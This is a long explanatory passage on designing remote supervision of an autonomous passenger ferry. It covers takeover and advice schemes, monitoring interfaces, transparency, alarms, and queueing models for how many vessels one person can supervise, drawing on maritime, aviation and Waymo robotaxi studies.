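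The same approach would suit the ferry, where the pie chart could count down the 37.5 seconds. But the display depends on the automation interpreting the situation correctly, and Porathe accepts that sometimes it will not. Asplund and Ulfvengren (2022) argue in *Engineer-Centred Design Factors and Methodological Approach for Maritime Autonomy Emergency Response Systems* that if an autonomous ship cannot bring itself to a safe state, it is in a situation that its engineers did not foresee or did not fully understand, and its support tools may then hinder the operator. A ferry supervisor therefore needs unprocessed camera and radar pictures next to the AI's summary, with one control to reach them.

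Porathe insists that automation must never disengage and leave an unprepared operator in control of the ship. The crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009 shows why. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had a little over four minutes before the crash but did not realise that the aircraft had stalled, and all 228 people aboard died. More time might not have helped without a clearer understanding of what was wrong.

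An automatic safety function can also act when a person should have been able to intervene. In March 2019, the cruise ship *Viking Sky* lost propulsion in a storm off Norway when a protective function shut down its diesel generators because their lubricating oil was low. The ship drifted to within about a ship's length of grounding before the crew restarted them. Porathe, who wrote before the final accident report, argues that the crew should have been able to postpone the shutdown, since sheltered water was only half an hour away. The ferry's supervisor likewise needs a way to postpone a stop in front of a ship, but the ferry should not allow a delay that would make it hit the kayak.

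For the takeover itself, he doubts that operators who have lost their ship-handling skills can manage fully manual control. He suggests several forms of control, which the ferry team could arrange from the least demanding to the most:

1. The supervisor chooses one of the AI's proposed manoeuvres.
2. The supervisor drags a waypoint on the chart, and the AI follows the new track.
3. The supervisor sets a heading and speed, and the AI holds them.
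4. In an emergency, the supervisor presses a button on a joystick and steers with it.

This arrangement lets the ferry lose autonomy gradually. An AI that can't choose between two tracks can still follow either one, so the supervisor only has to choose. Porathe also wants the automation to take account of the operator's "readiness level", a planned maximum response time that varies through the shift. If the ferry's supervisor has a readiness level of 60 seconds, the ferry should slow down at once, because 37.5 seconds will not be enough. All of this comes from a concept paper without trial results, so the team would need to test it.

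### Consulting the supervisor instead of handing over

A system that reaches a limit may need only an answer. Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg, in *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, describe a way for automation to consult a person and carry on with its work. They developed it with the Joint Control Framework and an imagined air traffic system in which automation resolves conflicts between aircraft while a controller sets goals and makes longer-term plans. The process has four steps:

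1. The automation identifies a decision that it has no authority to make, or cannot make well.
2. It works out whether to consult the controller and, if so, when and how.
3. The controller reads the question and answers it.
4. The automation turns the answer into a manoeuvre and carries it out.

In their example, two aircraft will pass too close to each other. The most efficient solution is to turn one of them slightly right, but this takes it nearer to the next controller's airspace than the rules allow. Turning left is permitted but adds distance. The automation prompts the controller to say whether the aircraft may fly 1.7 nautical miles closer to the boundary than usual, and reports that it has found no conflicting traffic on the other side. The controller only has to decide whether to call a colleague for permission. If the prompt only offered a choice between left and right, the controller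 would have to study the radar to find out what each turn involved.

The automation also chooses when to ask the controller. To find the latest time it can ask, it calculates when an answer would stop being useful and subtracts a fixed minimum thinking time. It also sets an earliest time, because distant problems may never develop. Between these limits, it looks for a moment when the controller is not busy, using signs such as eye movements and activity on the controls. If it finds none, or gets no answer, it turns the aircraft left.

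This method works only if the second-best plan is safe. Nylin and colleagues restrict it to non-critical situations and leave emergencies to alarms and backup systems. On the ferry, it would suit a departure that needs a ship pilot's agreement. The AI could ask the supervisor three minutes ahead whether to request that agreement, and wait at the quay if the supervisor doesn't answer. It would not suit the approaching kayak, because the ferry must not delay that request until the supervisor has a quiet moment.

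They tried the idea on one scripted scenario, in a simulator that replayed the traffic, and did not measure how controllers performed. They conclude that the controller no longer needs to monitor the automation, because their model does not include monitoring. But they designed the model that way, and the scenario assumed that the automation can detect when it reaches its limits. They also suggest treating a rise in unanswered questions as a sign that something is wrong with the timing or the workload, which would be easy to do in any control room.

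Advice and takeover differ in more than the amount of control.

| | Advice | Takeover |
|---|---|---|
| What the supervisor has to understand | The question and what each answer would lead to | Everything near the ferry that could affect its movement |
| Who steers | The AI | The supervisor, or the AI under direct commands |
| If nobody responds | The AI follows its second-best plan | The ferry slows down and stops |
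| Main risk | A wrong answer, or a question that omits something important | Poor control, and confusion over who is steering |
| When it suits | The AI can safely carry out any of the answers | The AI has misread the scene or has no workable plan |

Giving advice is usually quicker than taking over because the supervisor doesn't have to take control or give it back. If answering takes 16 seconds, compared with 27 for a takeover, the supervisor has 21.5 of the 37.5 seconds left. But the supervisor may answer the AI's question without noticing that it is the wrong one. For example, if the AI mistakes a swimmer for a buoy and asks whether to pass it on the left or right, neither answer is safe. Every request for advice should therefore include the option to stop or take over.

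### Handing control back

The driving studies above measured how control passes to the person, so they offer little guidance on how it should return to the AI. The supervisor may hand back control while the AI still can't handle the problem that prompted the takeover. If the AI misclassified a kayak as a wave, for example, it may make the same error as soon as it regains control. The supervisor should either keep control until the kayak is well clear or mark it on the display as an object to avoid.

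The team also needs a rule for when a conflict is over. Wang and Zhou counted a conflict as resolved when, for at least one second, time to collision had returned to its earlier level or the car had stopped closing on the vehicle ahead. A ferry moves more slowly than a car and paddlers can turn back, so the team might require 20 seconds, the time the ferry needs to stop.

A safe return to AI control could follow a fixed order. The supervisor asks the AI to resume, and the AI checks that the ferry is within its operational design domain and that the original trigger has cleared. It then shows the track and speed it intends to follow. The supervisor accepts them, and the ferry confirms that the AI has control. Since the ferry may have been stationary or moving slowly, it should accelerate gradually and let the supervisor cancel with one press. A supervisor hurrying to answer another ferry's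 request may be tempted to accept the track without checking it, so the system should not hand control back until the planned track is on the screen.

Control must also return to the AI if the data link fails while a supervisor is steering. If the ferry waits 2 seconds for the link to recover, it travels 5 m at full speed and then needs another 25 m to stop. The AI must therefore keep tracking nearby craft throughout every takeover, even when nobody is using its advice, so that it can choose a safe place to stop.

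## Designing the monitoring interface

Takeovers are rare, and a supervisor spends most of a shift watching ferries that need no help. When a takeover request arrives, the supervisor's knowledge of the situation depends largely on what the screens showed beforehand. The design team should therefore use its task analysis to list what the supervisor needs to know before it arranges cameras and gauges. Otherwise, it may fill the screens with whatever the sensors happen to measure.

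### From tasks to information requirements

Today's operators can help with the list even if the future job does not exist yet. Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, interviewed 27 experts on unmanned vehicles to find out what one person would need to supervise several vehicles about 20 years later. Each round of interviews used the results of the round before:

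1. Six experts corrected a grid of tasks. The rows were roles, such as vehicle operator and mission commander, and the columns were monitoring, detecting, assessing and deciding.
2. Thirteen experts from a commercial drone provider used coloured highlighters to mark how people and automation share each task now, and how they should share it in future.
3. Eight US Air Force trainers considered what a supervisor should see when automation has detected a problem.

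The second group marked most current tasks as done entirely by people. They expected automation to do much of the detecting and assessing in the future, but wanted people to stay more involved in deciding. The trainers wanted to see the general type and severity of a problem at once, and were willing to look up details such as its exact duration. Cook and Smallman asked about information, not about screen layouts, because their earlier research had shown the limits of experts' intuitions about displays.

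Operators' makeshift solutions are also useful evidence. Some operators wrote starting values on their screens with dry-erase markers so they could see how far a reading had moved. Tape or ink that a ferry skipper has put on an instrument probably indicates an information requirement.

When a team has no operators to interview, it can start from a scenario. Macbeth, Cummings and colleagues (2012), in *Interface Design for Unmanned Vehicle Supervision through Hybrid Cognitive Task Analysis*, designed a display for one person supervising a cargo drone and two scout drones that look for a safe route and landing site. They divided the mission into five phases and 28 tasks, drew it as a flow chart with 91 numbered blocks, and made a decision ladder for each complex decision. From these they derived 50 awareness requirements, each on the three levels of perceiving, understanding and foreseeing.

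One of these requirements was that the operator see hostile forces, weather and obstacles, know whether they made the cargo drone's route unsafe, and foresee how an unsafe route would affect the schedule. Each requirement carried the number of the block or ladder it came from, so a designer who wanted to remove something from the screen could check which task depended on it.

Macbeth and colleagues also marked the steps in each ladder that were too complex for an unaided person, such as comparing routes by safety, fuel and flight time. The display offered a tool for trying out different priorities in these steps. Engineers usually write the algorithm first, but here they began designing it after the display, to supply what the display needed. Macbeth and colleagues reported no test with users and left open whether designing the display first works better.

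The ferry's supervisor needs to know about the AI as well as the harbour. Human factors researchers call this automation awareness, and the VTT researchers use "AI awareness" to mean much the same thing. The team can use the same three levels for the AI and the harbour, as in these invented entries.

| Level | About the harbour | About the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive | Where nearby craft are and how they are moving | Which craft the AI is tracking, and who has control |
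| Understand | The kayak and the ferry will reach the same point at almost the same time | The AI intends to let the kayak pass ahead |
| Foresee | A ship will enter the lane in five minutes | Thickening fog will soon take the ferry outside its design domain |

A skipper aboard can get much of the information in the middle column by looking out of the window. Nobody can get the information in the right-hand column that way, so the interface has to supply all of it.

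### Ecological interface design

A conventional display might give the ferry's speed and the kayak's distance, bearing and speed as numbers, and leave the supervisor to work out whether the two will collide. In the early 1990s, Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen proposed ecological interface design, which draws the constraints from the abstraction hierarchy on the screen so that people can see limits and margins directly. They made one recommendation for each of Rasmussen's three kinds of behaviour:

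- For skill-based behaviour, let people act directly on the display, for example by dragging the planned track.
- For rule-based behaviour, give each constraint its own consistent visual sign, so that people who react to the sign are also reacting to the real limit.
- For knowledge-based behaviour, show how the system's purposes, functions and equipment are connected, so that people can reason about a problem nobody has foreseen.

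The kayak from the earlier example is 240 m ahead of the ferry and 70 m to the right, and is crossing the ferry's track at 0.7 m/s. An ecological display could add three things to the chart.

**Safe courses.** At 2.5 m/s, any course from about 7° left to 8° right of the current one would take the ferry within 30 m of the kayak. The display shades this range and connects it to the kayak with a line.

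A line shows the AI's planned course, with marks for the ferry's position every 30 seconds. If the line runs through the shading, the supervisor can see that the plan must include slowing down or stopping.

With the 45 m margin from the takeover example, the ferry must begin its automatic stop 240 − 45 − 25 = 170 m along its track, 68 seconds after it detects the kayak. A bar across the track marks this point, and an outline of the ferry beyond the bar shows where the ferry would stop.

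This picture shows an option that a supervisor could miss in a list of numbers. The ferry can turn 10° right immediately, pass behind the kayak, and later turn back by the same amount, which adds only about 3 seconds. Slowing down to let the kayak pass added about a minute.

The turn is safe only if the paddler keeps going. A paddler who stops after 40 seconds will be 42 m to the right of the original track, where the ferry is now heading. The shading should then move across the planned course, and the supervisor has (144 − 25 − 45) ÷ 2.5 ≈ 30 seconds before the automatic stop begins. The display could warn of this in advance with lighter shading for courses that would become unsafe if the kayak stopped.

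Naikar's review, described earlier, found that ecological displays generally helped with complex or unusual tasks. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) cites similar evidence from Bobbie Seppelt and John Lee's work on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Seppelt and Lee found benefits from a display that continuously showed the car's motion relative to other vehicles, making the automation's limits visible.

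In a 2017 experiment, Clark Borst and colleagues at Delft University of Technology tested whether an ecological display could help people judge automated advice. Sixteen participants monitored an air traffic control system that advised on keeping aircraft apart, with some of the advice based on faulty data. The display showed which headings and speeds were safe. When it also linked each unsafe zone to the aircraft that caused it, participants were better at detecting and diagnosing faults in complex traffic. But the links also seemed to encourage them to take over from the automation even when nothing was wrong. The experiment supports showing these links, but it provides weaker evidence on whether an ecological display is better than a conventional radar screen.

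An ecological display can mislead operators when its data are wrong, because shading based on a wrong position looks just as convincing as shading based on a correct one. *Design Principles for Human–Autonomy Interaction in the Maritime Domain* (Saghafian, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 69 Swedish maritime pilots who used a tool that predicts a ship's course. The pilots used it often and valued it, but many had no formal training in it, and they had difficulty detecting sensor errors. The ferry's display should therefore show radar echoes beneath the kayak symbols. An echo without a symbol may be a kayak that the AI has missed, and the chart will have no shading for it.

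### Transparency and its effects

An ecological display shows the limits the harbour places on the ferry's movement, and a transparent display also shows how the AI is operating within them. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) defines transparency as showing people what an automated system is doing, why, and what it will do next. On the ferry, this could be a short message: "Slowing to 1.25 m/s. Kayak crossing from the right. Full speed again when it is clear." The word "transparent" can be confusing because designers of remotely controlled robots also use it for a system that its user hardly notices.

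The 2022 review selected 17 experiments from 1,714 search results. About half were military, and none came from shipping. Transparency helped overall, and the results were most promising when people responded to a system's proposals or supervised it. In those tasks, situation awareness and performance tended to improve without extra workload. But the effects varied between tasks and designs, and some earlier reviewers had found the evidence inconclusive.

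Transparency could raise or lower workload, because more information takes more effort to read but leaves people less to work out for themselves. Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, examined the question for ships that avoid collisions automatically. The project began with the 2022 review. Researchers then observed and interviewed 11 navigators to establish what they needed to know, and five navigators took part in design workshops. *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) arranged these needs in layers that show what the system has perceived, how it reasons, what it has decided and what it plans to do.

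*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance* (2024) reports the final experiment, in which 34 navigators interpreted 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, at four levels of transparency. Greater transparency improved their situation awareness without raising their workload. Complex traffic made the task harder, but transparency cancelled its effect on situation awareness.

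Navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display included its reasoning. In the ferry's takeover example, the supervisor has 10.5 seconds to spare, and an explanation that takes five seconds to read uses nearly half of them. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise care in time-critical applications. The ferry's display could show the AI's full reasoning during quiet crossings, when the supervisor has time to learn how the AI behaves, and reduce it to one line in an urgent request. The navigators were also given situations to interpret, so the experiment does not show whether transparency would help someone notice a problem after a quiet hour.

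The form and timing of an explanation seem to matter too. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), students steered a simulated ship with an automated aid that gave wrong advice in 4 of the 32 scenarios that required a turn. In an earlier experiment with a similar aid, people had followed its advice only 71% of the time, although it was right 87% of the time. They accepted 89% of its advice to turn right, which agreed with the collision rules they had learned, but only 63% of its advice to turn left.

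In the first new experiment, Pharmer and colleagues made the aid take the collision rules into account and told 72 students beforehand what the aid considered. Compliance and safety both improved on the earlier results. The researchers credit the explanation, but the aid had also changed, so its advice may have agreed more often with what the students already believed. In the second experiment, the aid displayed its confidence with each recommendation, but this brought no benefit. Students also followed the aid less on difficult problems, where it was less reliable.

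### Explanations and passive monitoring

Pharmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency greatly improved accuracy, moderately improved speed, and made people depend more on the automation. That dependence is useful when the automation is right, but if the ferry's AI has mistaken a kayak for a wave, a clear message such as "No craft ahead" could lead the supervisor not to look.

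A simulator study with nautical students and licensed navigators suggests that this concern is realistic. *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen et al., 2025) tested labels, diagrams and simulations that made an AI's reasoning visible. According to Saghafian and colleagues, these improved situation awareness, particularly the ability to foresee events, and users were more satisfied. But too much transparency sometimes led participants to decide passively. Dettling and colleagues similarly argue that a person who only accepts or rejects suggestions stays passive even when the AI explains them well.

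Supporters of transparency can reply that they never claimed it was sufficient. Van de Merwe's thesis calls it a prerequisite for safe and effective supervision. The 2022 review found the most promising results for transparency in the roles that critics consider passive. Borst's participants became more inclined to take over when they could see more, so extra information does not always make people passive.

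The difference may arise because a display that justifies only the AI's choice gives the supervisor reasons to agree, whereas one that also shows the other safe courses gives the supervisor reasons to prefer one of those. No study described here compared the two designs directly, so this hypothesis needs testing. Either display can help only a supervisor who is looking at it, so a team needs other measures to keep supervisors watching.

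### Attention over quiet periods

In Mackworth's vigilance experiments, which Bainbridge drew on, participants did a task modelled on the work of wartime radar operators and detected fewer signals the longer they watched. Watching a harbour with moving traffic is less monotonous, and boredom had only minor effects on performance in the NTNU experiment described earlier. Neither study followed supervisors through months of uneventful shifts, the condition that matters most for a reliable ferry.

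Cabrall and colleagues sorted proposals for keeping supervisors engaged into six categories and checked how often 34 publications recommended each. The ferry measures in the table are invented.

| Approach | Share of publications | Possible measure on the ferry |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the supervising role | Under about 5% | Make the AI stop safely by itself and call staff only when needed |
| Reduce it, by automating for less of the time or automating less | About half | Have the supervisor steer some crossings |
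| Change how the role feels | Under about 20% | Let the supervisor and the AI steer together |
| Train, select or reward people | About half | Stage events and give feedback on the response |
| Support people's thinking | About 70% or more | Explain the AI's state and plans |
| Make use of the task and surroundings | About 70% or more | Show safe courses and margins in the harbour |

These shares show what researchers recommend, but they are weak evidence of what works. The sorting was also uncertain, since all three raters agreed on the main category for only six of the 34 publications, although at least two agreed on 27. The "avoid the role" category may be rare because Cabrall and colleagues searched for work on keeping people attentive in that role.

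Some of the more useful experiments reduced the person's monitoring role. Cabrall and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Raja Parasuraman and others in which people monitored automation better after temporarily taking back manual control. In another study, control alternated between the person and the automation every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. People performed better with shorter cycles but had to work harder, and the researchers concluded that very short cycles are disruptive when people have several tasks. In a driving simulator study, drivers controlled the car better when the automation returned control at fixed times than when it did so because they had looked away from the road for too long.

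For the ferry, this suggests scheduling manual crossings. Each ferry makes a crossing every ten minutes, and steering one crossing keeps the supervisor active for four minutes. A colleague has to watch the other ferries during that time. The practice would also help maintain steering skills, as Bainbridge recommended.

The psychologist Donald Norman made a more devious suggestion, which was to make an automated car seem less capable than it is, for example slightly wobbly, so that the driver is more careful. Cabrall and colleagues classify this as changing how the role feels. It might hold attention for a while, but it gives the driver a false picture of the automation. A ferry supervisor who has learned to ignore fake signs of uncertainty may also ignore real ones.

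It seems better to give monitoring a purpose. In a simulated unmanned-aircraft task, researchers linked each detection to an immediate, meaningful action and attributed lower workload partly to this link. Similarly, a ferry supervisor could mark a nervous-looking paddler on the chart, and the AI would then keep the ferry farther from that kayak.

### Alarms

Engineers often rely on alarms to catch what an inattentive supervisor misses. Cook and Smallman found that alarms in unmanned aircraft were often uninformative, were not prioritized and did not take the situation into account. Pilots of the MQ-9 Reaper, a large military drone, received the alert "aircraft not close to assigned altitude" for several different reasons. In one flight mode, the aircraft temporarily ignores altitude, then corrects itself. If the speed lever in the control station is not fully forward, the aircraft does not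 correct itself. Pilots had to search other screens to tell these cases apart, although the system already had the information.

A ferry could easily have the same fault. An "off track" alarm might sound because the AI is steering around a kayak or because a thruster is weak. Since the AI's planned deviations can be identified, the system can show them as ordinary information and reserve the alarm for unplanned ones. The alarm should then show what has failed, how serious it is and how much time is left.

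Cook and Smallman also distinguish reactive monitoring, in which people respond to alarms, from proactive monitoring, in which they notice a trend before it becomes a problem. Suppose fog is reducing the ferry's detection range from 250 m by 5 m a minute. An alarm at 175 m, the range at which the ferry has to call for help, would sound after 15 minutes. With a graph that shows the fall and extends the line to 175 m, the supervisor could see the problem coming much earlier. Since a crossing takes four minutes, the supervisor would have time to let every ferry finish and hold the next departures.

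More ferries produce more alarms, and a single cause can set off many of them. If a ferry's data link fails, the loss of its video, radar and position might each set off a separate alarm. If fog closes in, every ferry may raise the same alarm. The interface should group alarms by cause and show the individual ones on request. Otherwise the supervisor may spend the first half-minute clearing messages.

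Escalating alarms also have to fit the time available. Cabrall and colleagues found that, among cars on sale around 2017, a Tesla had the most warning stages for drivers who took their hands off the wheel. Its warnings escalated five times, and the last stage came 37 seconds after the first message. On the ferry, the automatic stop for an approaching kayak begins 37.5 seconds after detection, so a sequence that slow would use nearly all the time for a takeover. The ferry might sound its alarm at once and alert a second supervisor if nobody responds within five seconds.

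### Shore-centre interfaces in 2025 and 2026

There is little research on interfaces for remote ship operation. Saghafian and colleagues found only eight empirical maritime studies from 2013 to 2025 that met their criteria. In one of them, from 2018, participants monitored six cargo ships from shore using ordinary bridge equipment, such as radar, electronic charts and cameras. The unadapted equipment reduced situation awareness, slowed decisions and made people more likely to accept the automation's output. They also had difficulty checking information. A supervisor ashore can compare the radar only with other screens, without the direct view outside that an officer has on the bridge.

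*Designing a Remote Supervisory Operation Interface for Autonomous Urban Passenger Ferries* (Yang, 2026), a Chalmers master's thesis, proposes a layout for a service much like the invented one, using small ferries that the Cstrider project plans for the river in Gothenburg. The left-hand screen shows the whole fleet and which event needs attention first. For the selected event, the right-hand screen provides the evidence, the automation's recommendation, the means of contacting people and the possible responses. Smaller screens show the individual ferries but accept no commands.

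The supervisor can hold or stop a ferry, acknowledge or escalate an event, ask for assistance, or approve a recommendation. Placing these commands next to the evidence for an event should make the supervisor less likely to act on the wrong ferry, but a supervisor absorbed in that event may overlook the rest of the fleet. Yang based the design on expert interviews and scenarios, but only two participants from Cstrider reviewed the prototype. They found its general logic understandable and identified parts that needed work. Yang therefore presents the prototype as a basis for simulator tests and does not claim it is ready for service.

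The layout also leaves out full manual steering. A service that expects supervisors to steer in an emergency would need to add the joystick, the live camera view and the display showing who has control, then check that the supervisor can still see the other ferries while using them.

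## How many systems one person can supervise

The supervisor's time limits the size of the fleet, since a display can show twenty ferries as easily as two. Companies have a strong reason to push that limit because remote supervision saves money mainly on wages. In *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries*, Man and Persson (2026) visited Nordic ferries and shore centres and gathered the views of 44 maritime professionals. One operator's business model depended largely on reducing the onboard crew, which accounts for an estimated 50 to 60% of operating costs on short routes.

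### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate it from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person then needs to get it working acceptably again. Each robot takes up a share IT/(NT + IT) of the person's time, and fan-out is the inverse of that share:

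fan-out = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1.

If each ferry runs for 18 minutes between calls, whether for a stuck wheelchair or a kayak ahead, and each call takes the supervisor 2 minutes, fan-out is 18 ÷ 2 + 1 = 10. Ten ferries that each need 2 minutes in every 20 would take up all of the supervisor's time, so the estimate holds only if each call begins just as the previous one ends.

Neglect time also falls when obstacles are denser, so a ferry team should measure it on a summer Sunday when the canoe club is out, as well as on a quiet winter morning. People who distrust a robot step in sooner, which also shortens neglect time. Engineers can lengthen it by slowing the robot down, but Olsen and Goodrich note that this is not worthwhile if the robot's job is to arrive quickly.

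They also suggest measuring fan-out directly. Researchers can add robots until the results stop improving, or give a person too many robots and count how many are working acceptably at a typical moment. A ferry team could do either in a simulator.

### Waiting for attention

The formula leaves out the time that a vehicle spends waiting for help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, point out that people can solve only one complex problem at a time, so a second vehicle in trouble has to queue. A vehicle also waits if nobody has noticed its problem. They add both kinds of waiting time (WT) to the time each interaction takes:

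fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

In an experiment to measure these waits, 12 people each supervised four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions. One session had 7 events that forced a change of plan, and the other had 13. People took an average of 82 seconds to solve a problem once they had selected the drone. Drones in a queue waited 35 seconds on average, but those whose problem had gone unnoticed waited 264 seconds.

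In the busier session, counting the waits reduced the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the computer helped. The reduction was smallest for the most automated version, which armed and fired weapons by itself unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough.

One version highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested ways to spread the work. People became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed attention, and long queues formed. A ferry team that adds a workload planner to the supervisor's screen should check that it doesn't distract the supervisor in the same way.

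### The queue for six ferries

Ferries call for help, so the supervisor should notice most problems quickly, but a ferry may still have to wait its turn. Suppose one supervisor answers calls in the order they arrive, and running times and call lengths vary randomly, following exponential distributions with averages of 18 and 2 minutes. A ferry makes no new call while it is waiting or getting help.

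Let *Q* be the average number of ferries waiting or getting help, and *R* the average time from the start of a ferry's call to the end of the help. In this model, a ferry in a fleet of *N* finds, on average, the queue that the other *N* − 1 ferries would form without it. Each ferry ahead of it takes 2 minutes, and so does its own call:

*R*(*N*) = 2 × (1 + *Q*(*N* − 1)), and *Q*(*N*) = *N* × *R*(*N*)/(18 + *R*(*N*)).

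The team can start from *Q*(0) = 0, work up one ferry at a time, and subtract 2 minutes from *R* to get the wait. The last column of the table shows how many calls wait longer than 10.5 seconds, the time to spare in the takeover for the oncoming kayak.

| Ferries | Supervisor busy | Average wait | Calls that wait over 10.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 12 s | 9% |
| 3 | 29% | 26 s | 18% |
| 4 | 39% | 43 s | 27% |
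| 6 | 56% | 87 s | 45% |
| 8 | 71% | 151 s | 61% |
| 10 | 83% | 242 s | 76% |

With ten ferries, the average wait for a call is about four minutes, as long as a crossing. Even with six, the average wait is 87 seconds, more than twice the 37.5 seconds available for the kayak. Cummings and Mitchell report that studies have found significantly worse performance when people are busy more than 70% of the time. The supervisor of six ferries is busy only 56% of the time, so a manager who looked only at how busy supervisors were would miss the problem.

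The corrected formula doesn't reveal the problem either. With a wait of 87 seconds, or 1.45 minutes, it gives 18 ÷ (2 + 1.45) + 1 = 6.2, which seems to allow six ferries. The formula hides the problem because it averages over all calls, and most calls can wait a minute and a half. A ferry at the quay with salt on its camera loses only time, but the call about the kayak can't wait that long because the kayak keeps getting closer.

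The team therefore has to let urgent calls interrupt the call in progress, which is safe only if the interrupted ferry can hold its position or continue without help. Moving urgent calls to the front of the queue is not enough, because the supervisor would still be busy when 47.5% of them arrived. Under these assumptions, the call in progress has an average of 2 minutes left, so the average wait for an urgent call would be 0.475 × 120 = 57 seconds.

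Adding a second supervisor to share the six ferries helps even more, cutting the average wait to about 6 seconds. If two supervisors share twelve ferries, the average wait is about 38 seconds, less than half what it is when each supervises six separately. However, both supervisors then have to keep up with all twelve ferries.

Neither measure guarantees an answer in time, so the ferry still needs its automatic stop. With the stop in place, a long wait normally causes a delay rather than a collision.

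### The cost of switching between systems

A call takes longer if the supervisor has just been thinking about another ferry. Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation (context acquisition), planning what it should do, and telling it. They expect context acquisition to be the main limit on fan-out, the number of robots one person can control, however capable the robots become. If a computer chooses the robot, the person saves that time but may need longer to work out why the robot needs help.

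If switching adds 30 seconds to each ferry call, fan-out falls from 10 to 18 ÷ 2.5 + 1 = 8.2. With six ferries, the average wait rises from 87 to 141 seconds. The wait grows by 62% although calls are only 25% longer, because each ferry in the queue also waits through the extra time added to the calls ahead of it.

Switching between vessels can also cause mistakes. The experts and experienced mariners Man and Persson interviewed consistently warned of a "carryover effect", in which an operator applies what they know about one vessel to another. For example, a ferry supervisor might think a paddler has seen the ferry when they are remembering a different paddler and a different ferry. The interviewees expected the risk to grow when vessels differ in their routes, traffic, battery charge and alarms.

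At one shore centre in the study, a backup operator watches the rest of the fleet while a colleague handles a critical event. Participants thought this arrangement might be fragile with larger fleets. The backup operator has to make the same kind of switch, for several vessels at once and with little notice.

These are mostly expectations, since many of the control centres are still being developed and nobody in the study measured how often carryover occurs. They fit the NTNU result on supervising three vessels. Olsen and Goodrich recommend displaying on the screen what people would otherwise have to remember. For the ferry, a line beside each camera picture could show the last event and any open problem, such as "Paddler on the left has not reacted to the horn".

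### Calls that arrive together

The queue model assumes that ferries call for help independently of each other. Fog breaks that assumption because it affects the whole harbour. If all six ferries call at once and each call takes 2 minutes to handle, the first ferry gets help immediately and the last waits 10 minutes. The average wait is 5 minutes, even though the ferries may have called no more often than usual over the month.

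On 20 December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco sent requests to remote assistants faster than the assistants could answer them. A substation fire had cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses (Fortune, 2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and they wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion.

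Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They had no notable trouble with the dark signals for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their normal volume and took longer than usual to answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. In more than 96% of these, the car drove on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the rest. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so the dark signals caused fewer than 1,593. Waymo did not disclose how many requests the cars made or how long they waited, the figures another designer would most need.

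Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the stopped cars were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately. Operators who answer requests in order of arrival could waste time on a car that is still blocked.

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was much smaller. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Staff can also now mark a whole region as having a power cut, so that cars there send fewer requests and one decision can replace many separate answers.

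The ferry team could do the same for fog, with a single command that lets every ferry finish its crossing and then holds it at the quay. A mistake in that command would affect the whole fleet, so it should be checked more carefully than a command to one ferry. It should also leave out any ferry that has reported a different problem, such as a weak thruster.

### Planned and actual staffing ratios

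Published ratios of systems to operators vary widely, partly because the operators do different jobs. In *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, Porathe describes MUNIN, a European research project on unmanned cargo ships in which he took part. The project planned for one operator to monitor up to six ships in "relaxed conditions". Porathe would have operators make decisions that are one to ten minutes away and leave split-second decisions to the ship.

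Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich (2026), in *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams*, present a cockpit display that lets a fighter pilot manage several drones, eight in their example. A planning system proposes plans for what each drone should do, and the pilot compares them and chooses one. Fighter pilots helped develop the display but have not yet evaluated it. The paper also cites a review of drone-swarm interfaces that advises against frequent task switching because it harms situation awareness.

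The robotaxi figure comes from an operating service. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

| Setting | Ratio | What the people do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo ships (MUNIN) | Up to 6 ships to one operator | Monitor the ships actively | Research plan |
| Nordic ferries (Man and Persson) | 4 to 6 vessels to two navigators and one engineer | Supervise navigation and machinery | One operator's vision |
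| Military drones (Ernst and colleagues) | 8 drones to one pilot | Supervise the mission and choose between plans | Design concept |
| Robotaxis (Waymo) | About 43 cars to one agent | Answer the cars' requests | In service |

The ferry operator's plan is far more cautious than MUNIN's, with at most two vessels for each person on duty. This may be because the crossings are shorter, the waters are busier and the battery systems need an engineer's attention.

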